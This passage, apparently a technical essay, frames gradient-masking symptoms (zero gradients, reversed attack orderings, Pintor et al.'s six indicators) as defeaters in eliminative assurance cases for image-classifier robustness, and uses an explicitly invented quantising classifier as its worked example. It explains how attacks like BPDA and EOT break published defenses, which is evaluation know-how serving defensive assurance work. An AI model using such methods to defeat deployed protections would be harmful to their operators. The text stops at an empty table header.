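# Gradient Masking Symptoms and Attack Classes as Defeaters in Eliminative Assurance Arguments

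## What is an eliminative argument, and why would a robustness claim need one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues note in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) that standards like ISO 26262, which covers the electronics in road vehicles, require one. Regulators in some jurisdictions do too. Eliminative argumentation is one way to build such a case. It involves listing the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and trying to remove them one by one. Each defeater removed increases confidence in the claim.

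Eliminative argument comes from safety engineering, but it fits a claim that machine-learning researchers often make, that a model resists adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. Researchers usually support this claim with a set of failed attacks. An attack can fail because there was no such input to find or because it searched badly, and the model's measured accuracy may be the same either way.

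### Claim, evidence and the rule between them

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a court case, in which a lawyer needs both evidence and an argument for why that evidence bears on guilt. In the paper's smallest example, the top claim is that a system is safe. Two narrower claims support it, that engineers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, and evidence supports those claims. The diagram leaves out the rule that connects the narrower claims to the top one, something like "a system with no remaining hazards is safe". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a rule a warrant. People often leave the warrant unstated, which makes it easy to overlook that an unlisted hazard C may remain after A and B are gone.

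An assurance case that presents only supporting evidence is also easy to believe for bad reasons. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had flown for thirty years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, take that danger seriously but still build their cases on a positive argument, in which evidence and reasoning support the top claim directly. They use defeaters to record doubts about parts of the argument, and a case stays open until someone refutes each doubt, repairs the flaw or accepts it as a residual risk. They describe eliminative argumentation as a contrary approach that argues negatively, by refuting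 all the reasons why the top claim could be false.

A positive argument for robustness is not always available, because it needs support such as a mathematical proof that no small change to the input can alter the model's answer. Some defenses come with such a proof, but the nine that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rested on experiments. Those nine came from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and the paper set aside two others that made provable claims. For a model like those nine, the evidence is that people tried to break it and could not. An eliminative argument can use that evidence, but it also needs a list of reasons why the attempts might have failed.

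### Three types of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues recognise only three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false. An undermining defeater is a reason a piece of evidence may not be valid. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is valid.

Their illustration, adapted from Toulmin, is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater would be that Harry has renounced his citizenship, which makes the conclusion false. An undermining defeater would be that he was really born in London, which makes the evidence false, though he may well be British. An undercutting defeater would be that both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, in which case birth there does not by itself make him British. Undercutting is easy to confuse with rebutting,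 but the parents' nationality only removes this reason for thinking Harry is British. It does not show that he isn't, since he might have naturalised later.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, examine the claim that a medical device's design controls keypad entry errors. They begin every rebutting or undercutting defeater with "Unless" and every undermining one with "But". Users might interpret the key markings differently, so the case needs a narrower claim that the markings are unambiguous. A design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors support this claim. "But the reviewed design is not the current design" undermines the review. They then write out the rule that a reader would otherwise assume without noticing, "If results of a review reveal no ambiguities, keypad markings are unambiguous." Stating the rule makes it easier to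 see the objection, "Unless the review process was deficient". They examine the logs in the same way, noting that there may have been too few trials to cover every confusing situation, or that the users or conditions of use may have been atypical.

This is what they mean by refining a doubt. An engineer can check the doubt that "the users in the trial were atypical", but "the keypad may cause errors" is too vague to act on. Refinement could continue forever, which they concede disturbs people new to the idea, but in practice it stops when the people building the case find no further doubt credible. In the keypad example, the doubts about atypical users and atypical conditions stay open as residual doubt. A score of i|n means that i of the n identified doubts have been eliminated.

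In an eliminative argument, a successful test does not by itself support a robustness claim. Goodenough and colleagues call such evidence meaningless until someone says which reason for doubt it removes.

### Adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

Given an image x with true label y, an adversarial input is a second image x′, close to x, that the classifier does not label y. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to x. Under the distance measure ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Colour values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) lets an attacker change each value by up to eight levels. The altered image looks much like the original to a person.

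Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. For n test images and a classifier c,

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[\,c(x')=y_i\,]$$

where the last term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image counts only if the answer is right at the worst permitted point. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that one could in theory find worst cases by trying every permitted change, and that this is usually hopeless in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly 10<sup>3780</sup> candidates for one image. So an evaluator runs an attack instead. The attack settles on some x′ for each image, and the evaluator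 counts the right answers that are left. Since the worst point is at least as bad as the point the attack settled on, the count can match R or exceed it but never fall below it. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

How strong an attack can be depends partly on what the attacker knows, so the threat model must specify the attacker's knowledge as well as their goals and abilities. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the whole mechanism, and to keep secret only what they can replace easily and an attacker cannot extract with queries. Under this rule, defenders may keep secret the random numbers that a model draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector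 that it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtraction.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both to attack networks and to train them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD tries to raise the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. They move every value a small step α in its direction, and if a value has left the permitted range, they put it back at the edge, which is the "projection" in the name. They repeat this from each new point for a set number of steps, such as 100, and check whether the model now gives a wrong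 label. One step is $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\right)$, where L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, S is the set of permitted changes and Π is the projection. If the label has not changed, the attacker can start again from another random point.

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients do not help an attacker find them. A gradient-based attack like PGD may then fail even though, as Carlini and colleagues stress, the space of adversarial inputs has not shrunk.

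### The hidden inference rule

An ordinary robustness evaluation, laid out as an assurance case, has an obvious gap between its evidence and its claim. The evidence is that certain attacks failed, but the claim is that no attack within the threat model succeeds, or at least that none succeeds on more than a stated share of inputs. Evaluators connect the two with a rule they seldom need to state, that if these attacks fail, adversarial inputs are rare. The step from clean logs to an unambiguous keypad relies on the same kind of rule. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the general version for software, which is that success in tests implies a working system unless the tests missed important conditions.

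An exception matters more when there is an adversary, because the attacker chooses the conditions. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, but an attacker needs only one and will search for it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Athalye and colleagues describe the same point as an asymmetry, since one working attack is enough to refute the defender's claim.

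The rule does have some support, and the best case for it comes from Mądry and colleagues. For each of a handful of images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the image and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This makes it reasonable to suspect that no other attack of the same family would do much better, and they conjectured as much for attackers who use only gradients. They did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and they wrote that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst input. Their evidence also comes from networks whose gradients were useful to the search, so it provides little assurance about a model whose gradients are not.

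Athalye and colleagues found that such models were common. Seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the defenders had chosen. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its designers' attack left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, while the attack by Athalye and colleagues left 0% on a model of the same design. Applying the hidden rule to the designers' result would have certified a classifier with no robustness at that budget.

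Nine papers from one conference are a small, old sample, but later results give no strong reason to be less skeptical. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a disappointing result for a more recent defense and argues that, after so many failures, a new defense without a proof needs strong evidence.

### An invented classifier

A hypothetical classifier, whose figures here are all invented, sorts CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes. Before an image reaches the network, a preprocessor quantises the pixels, rounding each value to one of a few levels, and then adds newly drawn random noise. The developers claim at least 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in the white-box setting that Athalye and colleagues use, where the attacker knows everything except the random draws, including the architecture, weights, rounding levels and noise distribution.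 Their first evidence is a 100-step PGD attack that leaves 62% accuracy.

Because of the noise, the classifier may label the same image differently each time, so the claim is ambiguous until a convention settles what counts as correct. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduces a public ranking of robust models, notes that even the definition of robust accuracy differs for randomised models. Its rules exclude these models, as well as models with zero gradients, such as those that quantise their inputs, so the invented classifier would be ineligible on both counts. For this example, an image counts as correctly classified if the classifier gives the right label on more than half of the noise draws. This convention is also invented, and the choice of convention can change the result. Against one randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations of up to 0.031,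 but when they required a wrong label in ten out of ten trials, they reported only that accuracy was below 10%.

Both parts of the preprocessor may be masking gradients. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can stall at its starting point. Because of the noise, a gradient computed on one draw is a poor guide to the next draw. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that defenses that inject noise often get most of their apparent robustness from this kind of gradient interference.

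The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 6,200 of them survived the attack (invented), and the claim needs 5,000. The claim is true if PGD overlooked adversarial inputs for at most 1,200 of the survivors. Nothing in the 62% figure bears on how many it overlooked, and the figure is compatible with a robust accuracy of zero. As an eliminative argument, the developers' case starts out like this:

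- Claim: the classifier has at least 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who knows everything except the random draws.
- Evidence: a 100-step PGD attack leaves 62% accuracy.
- Inference rule: if this attack leaves 62% accuracy, at most half of the test images are misclassified or have an adversarial input within the budget.
- Rebutting defeater: unless some other attack within the threat model leaves less than 50%.
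- Undermining defeater: but the attack ran on a different version of the model.
- Undercutting defeater: unless the attack failed because the gradients gave it no useful direction.

If the run is valid, it removes only the doubt that this attack with these settings refutes the claim. It does not remove the undercutting defeater, and a run of 1,000 steps would not either if the gradient were zero at every step.

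## Which observations show that an attack failed for the wrong reason?

The invented classifier's 62% could mean that PGD found nearly all the adversarial inputs, or that it found almost none, perhaps because the model's gradients were useless. An evaluator can often tell which by checking whether attacks that should be weaker than PGD do worse, or by examining the steps of the PGD run.

### How gradients become useless

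One of the three causes Athalye and colleagues name is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Numerical problems can have the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a case in image classifiers trained on voting data, where no part of the design was meant to stop an attacker. After training, the models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so when the computer rounds the correct class's probability up to 1, the gap and the gradient both become zero. A modified loss avoided the problem.

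Stochastic gradients come from models that draw random numbers when they classify, so the attacker needs the gradient averaged over many draws. One defense of this kind switches off randomly chosen neurons, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues found that summing the gradients from ten draws gave a useful direction. They also had to fix gradients that exploded when the code divided by numbers close to zero, so a single defense can have more than one cause of unusable gradients.

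Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain acts as one very deep network, so its derivative is a product of many factors and tends to shrink toward zero or grow without limit. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image-generating model to nudge each input toward typical training images before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacks on the full system, partly because the gradients would vanish, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ignored the nudging step when they computed gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

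These three causes describe defenses whose design breaks the gradient. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. Its gradient may then exist, be free of randomness and be computed correctly, but still be misleading. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks. The loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attacker who took one long step in that direction overshot the peak.

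### Why a weaker attack should never win

Any measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so if an evaluator runs several attacks, the lowest result is the best bound among them. Counting only the images that survive every attack gives a bound at least as good. For a set of attacks A, where a(x) is the altered image that attack a settles on,

$$R(\epsilon)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[\,c(a(x_i))=y_i\,]\ \le\ \min_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,c(a(x_i))=y_i\,]$$

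Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the middle figure.

If one attacker can do everything another can do, and more, the stronger attacker's best result must be at least as good, because it can run the same search and submit the same altered images. So if the weaker attacker does better in an evaluation, the evaluator did not run the best search available to the stronger one. This inference requires no theory of gradients and no knowledge of the model.

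Gradient masking would explain a reversed order, but so would a bug or too few steps. The reversal also doesn't show how far the true accuracy lies below the lower of the two measured accuracies.

### The symptoms

Each of the four symptoms that Athalye and colleagues list is either a reversed order or an impossible result. They wrote that every masking defense they knew of showed at least one, but that the list might not cover every case.

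A one-step attack should not beat a multi-step attack, because the multi-step attacker could stop after the first step. When the one-step attack does better, the longer search has probably become stuck at a local optimum, a point that is best only among nearby points. The usual one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient.

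A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows. Masking does not stop gradient-free attacks in the same way as gradient-based ones, because they do not use the model's gradients. The same is true of transfer attacks, which craft inputs against a substitute model and then try them on the real one. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the RobustBench ranking had begun to flag evaluations in which a black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks did.

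The two attacks must share a budget for this comparison to count as proof. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual training records. On three of these models, PGD stopped improving even with more steps or a larger budget. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, fooled the three models on 81% to 95% of images at a budget of 1. However, that budget limited the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 distance), while PGD's limited the change to each pixel. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, which a per-pixel budget of 0.3 forbids, so PGD could not always have made the same changes as the Boundary Attack. Comparing models under the Boundary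 Attack alone gives better evidence. At the same budget of 1, it fooled two normally trained models on only 19% and 28% of images, so the models that looked hard to attack with PGD were easier to attack without gradients.

An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed every time, since the attacker can replace the image with a photograph of something else. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is already enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing. When Gomes ran PGD without a limit against a published defense called Adversarial Interpolation, the defense kept 4% accuracy. Even with so little accuracy left in that test, PGD greatly overestimated the defense's accuracy at the ordinary budget of 8/255, leaving 73.5% where AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, left 39%.

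Random sampling should not find adversarial inputs that a gradient-based attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with larger changes and limiting the search to smaller ones each time a point fools the model. Because random sampling is a very inefficient way to search thousands of pixel values, its success is good evidence that the gradient-based attack failed for the wrong reason, but an evaluator learns little if it finds nothing.

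Carlini and colleagues add two checks that need only a single attack, run at different settings. The first is that the attack's success rate should not fall as the perturbation budget grows, because every change permitted under a small budget is also permitted under a larger one. FGSM fails this check on a network that Gomes trained on FGSM inputs at 16/255. The attack raised the network's accuracy from 71% on unaltered images to 77% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%.

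Evaluators can also make this check useless by accident. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests an attention model built on quantum computing, carries over the best point found at each smaller budget to the larger ones. This gives a fairer estimate, but the loss on the combined curve can never fall as the budget grows, so checking the curve's direction is uninformative. The paper therefore also keeps the separate PGD runs, in which the loss fell at some larger budget in 5 of the 40 distinct cases. All 50 evaluated rows still passed the paper's four masking checks, including the one on the combined curve.

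An attack's success should also not fall as the number of steps grows, provided the attack keeps the best point it has visited. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the steps and checking whether success rises at all. They say white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though some cases have required a million.

A flat success curve is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues want success to level off, because until it does the attack has not converged. Boenisch and colleagues treat levelling off below 100% as a possible sign of masking. Both readings are reasonable, since a search stops improving both when it has found the worst inputs and when it is stuck. A flat curve is evidence of masking only if another attack succeeds more often, or if the budget is so large that the attack should have succeeded on every image.

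### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that their defense raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. The defense encodes each pixel as l bits, one per level, and sets bit k to 1 if the pixel's value is greater than k/l. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, this encoding gives ordinary PGD a zero gradient almost everywhere, so Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack, which searches over the bits, and trained the network against seven steps of it.

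The designers also ran a transfer test, using adversarial inputs made against an ordinary network that had been trained to resist attack. The thermometer network classified 67% of these correctly, against roughly 80% under the white-box attack. If both tests used the same images, at least 13% of the images had an adversarial input that the white-box attack missed. A white-box attacker could also have run the transfer attack, so the designers' own results showed that 80% was too high a figure to report for that attacker.

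Athalye and colleagues took the two figures as a sign of shattered gradients. After reproducing the 80% accuracy, they applied BPDA, replacing each hard threshold with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network with the same kind of adversarial training but no thermometer encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model worse. They attributed this to training against a weak attack, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one. The transfer test had correctly indicated a problem, but it lowered accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 50 for BPDA.

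Pintor and colleagues list the same evaluation as an example of an attack that stopped too soon, after seven steps. A transfer attack can outperform both a search that stops early and a search with bad gradients, so the transfer attack's greater success does not show which fault mattered more.

### Exceptions

Some models may reject an input instead of classifying it, so the evaluator has to decide whether a rejection counts as a successful attack. If it doesn't, the argument from grey images fails, because the model can simply reject them. The argument from replacement mostly holds, because an attacker with no limit can still submit a genuine photograph of another class, and a useful model has to accept most of those. A gradient-based search may still fail to find an input that the model accepts as another class. Pintor and colleagues found that the attack on one rejecting model, Deep Neural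 Rejection, sometimes got trapped among inputs that the model rejects. When they changed the loss to avoid that region and increased the number of steps, accuracy dropped from 75% to 3%.

Comparing two attacks on a randomised model requires a fixed rule for what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model mislabels an altered image on 60% of its random draws. Under the majority rule adopted for the invented classifier, the attack has succeeded. Under a rule that demands ten wrong answers out of ten, it succeeds with a probability of 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Two attacks scored under different rules can therefore be ranked wrongly even when both searches worked properly. An attack that stops as soon as it sees a wrong label also benefits from lucky draws, and more queries give it more chances of getting one. Scoring every final image again on fresh draws removes that advantage. Carlini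 and colleagues also warn that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat the gradient-free attacks of their time, so a failed black-box attack on such a model is weak evidence of robustness.

Sampling noise matters when the attacks ran on different images. Gomes reports 38% accuracy under PGD and 36% under a black-box attack for a network trained with PGD at 16/255. This two-point reversal of the expected order could easily be chance, because the black-box results are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images, and the standard error for a sample of that size is nearly five points. Sampling noise is not a problem if both attacks run on the same images and the model is not random. In that case, a single image that the weaker attack breaks and the stronger one does not proves that the stronger attack missed something. Carlini and colleagues accept that there will be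 a few such images in practice, so a robustness claim depends on how many there are.

### Six indicators from inside the attack

Comparing attacks can show that a search failed, but often not why. Pintor and colleagues instead examine the gradient-based attack as it runs. They define six indicators, each of which detects a different fault and has a corresponding repair.

The first two come before the attack, on a sample of ten images. I<sub>1</sub>, unavailable gradients, equals 1 if the gradient at an image has zero length or if computing it produces an error. The repair is BPDA. I<sub>2</sub>, unstable predictions, measures how much the loss jumps about in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. The evaluator draws s = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, records the loss L<sub>i</sub> at each and compares it with the loss L<sub>0</sub> at the image itself:

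$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The indicator equals 1 if V is at least 10%. Two defenses with noisy gradients averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on this measure, and no other model exceeded about 0.03, so the exact threshold hardly mattered for the models tested. The fix is to average over many draws or nearby points, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

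After the attack has run on every image, the evaluator checks three more indicators. I<sub>3</sub>, silent success, equals 1 if the attack passed through an adversarial input but returned a point that was not adversarial. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries, which returned the last point instead of the best. The bug can make an attack do worse with more steps even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. The fix is to keep the best point and return it.

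I<sub>4</sub>, incomplete optimisation, shows whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. The evaluator records the best loss found by each step t, written b<sub>t</sub>, and calculates how much of the total improvement over n steps came in the last ten:

$$D(x)=\left|\frac{b_{n}-b_{n-10}}{b_{n}-b_{0}}\right|$$

If D is at least 1%, the attack needs more steps or a larger step size. An attack that never moved also passes this check, because its curve is flat too. Defensive distillation, a defense whose gradients were zero, scored exactly 0 on D, so I<sub>4</sub> means little until I<sub>1</sub> is clear.

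I<sub>5</sub>, transfer failure, equals 1 if the altered image fools the substitute that the attacker optimised against but not the real model. This can happen when an evaluator removes a component that is hard to attack, such as JPEG compression, and attacks the rest, hoping the result carries over. The fix is to include every component of the defense in the attack, though Pintor and colleagues concede that this is hard to automate.

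If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator checks I<sub>6</sub>, unconstrained attack failure. I<sub>6</sub> equals 1 for an image if an attack with no budget limit fails on it, and the suggested fix is a different loss function. This is the unbounded check from Athalye and colleagues, applied separately to each of ten sampled images.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses, using 100 images for each accuracy figure.

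| Defense | Indicators equal to 1 in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>6</sub> | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | I<sub>2</sub>, I<sub>3</sub>, I<sub>4</sub>, I<sub>6</sub> | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | I<sub>2</sub>, I<sub>3</sub>, I<sub>4</sub> | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | I<sub>4</sub>, I<sub>6</sub> | 48% | 0% |
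| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | I<sub>4</sub>, I<sub>6</sub> | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | I<sub>1</sub>, then I<sub>5</sub> | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | I<sub>4</sub>, I<sub>6</sub> | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired for an undefended network, whose accuracy PGD reduced to 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. So the indicators separate these flawed evaluations from two sound ones. But the test favoured the indicators, because the authors picked most of the seven defenses knowing that the original evaluations were wrong.

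Their use of I<sub>6</sub> on newer models is less convincing. They ran a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size against six published models. Without a budget limit, it failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Yet Gomes ran ordinary PGD without a limit on three of the same models, by Carmon et al., Wu et al. and Sehwag et al., and reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. The failures therefore seem specific to the self-adjusting version. An attack can also fail over a long distance and still search well within 8/255, so I<sub>6</sub> is a good reason to try another loss but weak evidence against a bounded result.

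In the simpler case of the invented classifier, the developers compute the gradient on ten images and find that its length is exactly zero every time (invented) because of the rounding. I<sub>1</sub> therefore equals 1, which explains the original run. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never left its random starting points. The 62% is the classifier's accuracy at one random point near each image. The developers then run a transfer attack from an undefended network, score it under the same majority rule and find that it leaves 55% accuracy (invented). At least 700 of the 6,200 surviving images therefore had adversarial inputs that PGD missed. The claim of 50% still holds, but with a margin of 500 images instead of 1,200.

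### Measuring masking by degree

The checks so far mostly give a yes or a no, but Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree and tests five measures of it on CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two best measures is the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average similarity between the changes at successive PGD steps, and it is low when the attack keeps changing direction. The length of the gradient and the error of a linear approximation to the network near the image both did fairly well. The fifth measure, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, did worst.

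On the FGSM–PGD measure at 8/255, the published defenses without signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Two suspect defenses, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, scored 0.45 and 0.48. The simple networks that Gomes had identified as masked scored between 0.07 and 0.22. The ranking is sensible, and the measure takes far less compute than AutoAttack. But an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, slightly below the lowest masked one, so the score can't be interpreted without an accuracy figure. Part of the agreement is also built in, because Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, which a measure of disagreement between the two attacks should track anyway. Gomes notes that scores also depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust model as a reference point.

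Two more recent papers interpret gradient length in opposite ways. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes an input-filtering defense, reports a median length of 1.67 on ImageNet and treats this as healthy because the gradients neither vanish nor explode. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, treats an average length above 0.1 as a sign of masking. Its designers chose that threshold to catch at least 92% of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. If Auto-ART's scale matches Gomes's, the threshold would also flag two undefended networks, at 0.21 and 0.25, and miss Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, both at about 0.02. Gradient length depends on the model and the data, so a single threshold is unlikely to work for all of them.

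*DRIFT* also checks whether the gradient is correct. It nudges the image a little in ten random directions and compares the change in loss with what the gradient predicts. The typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, which *DRIFT* calls small, but it may not be small if it is an absolute difference. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of the gradient's length, or 0.004 here. The error would then be about as large as the slope being measured. Even a better match would only show that the gradient is correct very close to the image, so the networks with the sharp early peak in their loss could still pass.

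*Auto-ART* avoids relying on gradient length alone by reporting masking only when at least two of three signals are present. The other two signals are a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results and a gradient that is sensitive to noise. The gap in the thermometer evaluation was about 0.13, just too small to count. The invented classifier would also go unreported. Its gradient has zero length, which is below the threshold, but its gap is 0.07, so at most one signal could be present even though PGD never moved.

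## What kind of defeater does each symptom support?

After measuring 62%, the developers of the invented classifier learned that the gradient has zero length and that a transfer attack leaves 55%. Each observation becomes a defeater only once the developers say which part of the eliminative argument it puts in doubt. That determines whether they need a better test or a weaker claim.

### Features, symptoms and defeaters

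A defeater is a stated doubt, and both design features and symptoms are evidence for it. A design feature can give a reason for doubt before anyone runs a test. For example, a reader who knows only that the classifier contains a quantiser can write "Unless the quantiser made the gradients useless". A symptom is something an evaluator observes in a test, such as a gradient of zero length.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with separate fields for the defeater, its source (such as an expert review or incident report) and its trigger (the conditions that cause the problem). In the paper's drone example, the defeater is that the aircraft's sensors can disagree and cause it to miss an obstacle. The source is post-flight analysis, and the trigger is mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon. Recording the source helps reviewers distinguish a defeater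 with empirical grounds from a hypothetical one, such as the doubt about the quantiser before the developers measured the gradient.

A hypothetical defeater can still be true when no symptom appears. Popovic and colleagues studied Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and had passed a check for five masking symptoms. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, one version kept 60.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 50.9% for the same network without noise. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made it less robust. Their other fifteen noisy networks were also less accurate than their noiseless counterparts under PGD with averaging. The randomness alone was enough reason to record the defeater, and an evaluator who waited for a symptom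 would have missed the problem.

A symptom can also support more than one defeater. In the evaluation of thermometer encoding, either bad gradients or a search that stopped too early could explain the transfer attack's greater success. Pintor and colleagues divide such faults into loss-landscape failures, which come from the model and the choice of loss whatever attack the evaluator runs, and attack-optimisation failures, which come from the way the attack runs. A successful transfer attack doesn't show which kind of fault is present, so the evaluator has to record both doubts and test them separately.

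### Sorting symptoms by type

A search found no published mapping from these symptoms to types of defeater. The six indicators from Pintor and colleagues come closest, since each has a matching fault and repair, but they are not tied to parts of an assurance argument. General classifications also exist, such as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which draws on publicly available safety cases. The table below instead applies the three definitions from Goodenough and colleagues to the symptoms.

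A defeater is undermining if it shows that the statement of evidence is false. A zero gradient supports an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the inference rule that leads from "this attack leaves 62%" to "at most half of the images are misclassified or have an adversarial input". The evidence itself is still true, since the developers did run 100 steps of PGD and 62% of the images did survive. A defeater is rebutting only if its truth would make the claim false.

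The kind of defeater depends on how the developers word their evidence. Goodenough describes an undermining defeater as a reason why an evidence assertion would be wrong. If the developers had written "the strongest white-box attack leaves 62%", the zero gradient would have made that assertion doubtful and so supported an undermining defeater. Recording only what the test measured is safer, because any further interpretation then has to appear in the inference rule, where a reviewer can challenge it.

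Authors also disagree about the types of defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recognise only undercutting and rebutting defeaters in *Assurance 2.0*, which sets out a method for building assurance cases. One of their examples of undercutting is a test oracle (the means of judging whether a test passed) that engineers had validated against a previous version of the system. Goodenough and colleagues, however, count a review of an outdated design as undermining. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for systems with machine-learning components, also use two types. Three types are more useful for a robustness claim because the repairs differ. If engineers tested the wrong model, they need to run the same attack on the right one, but if the gradients were useless, they need a different attack.

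The conference version of Athalye et al.'s paper lists five symptoms, the fifth being that a larger budget does not increase the attack's success. The table includes all five, along with several observations from inside the attack and one about the tested model.

| Observation | Part of the argument in doubt | Type | Wording | Can the 50% claim survive? |
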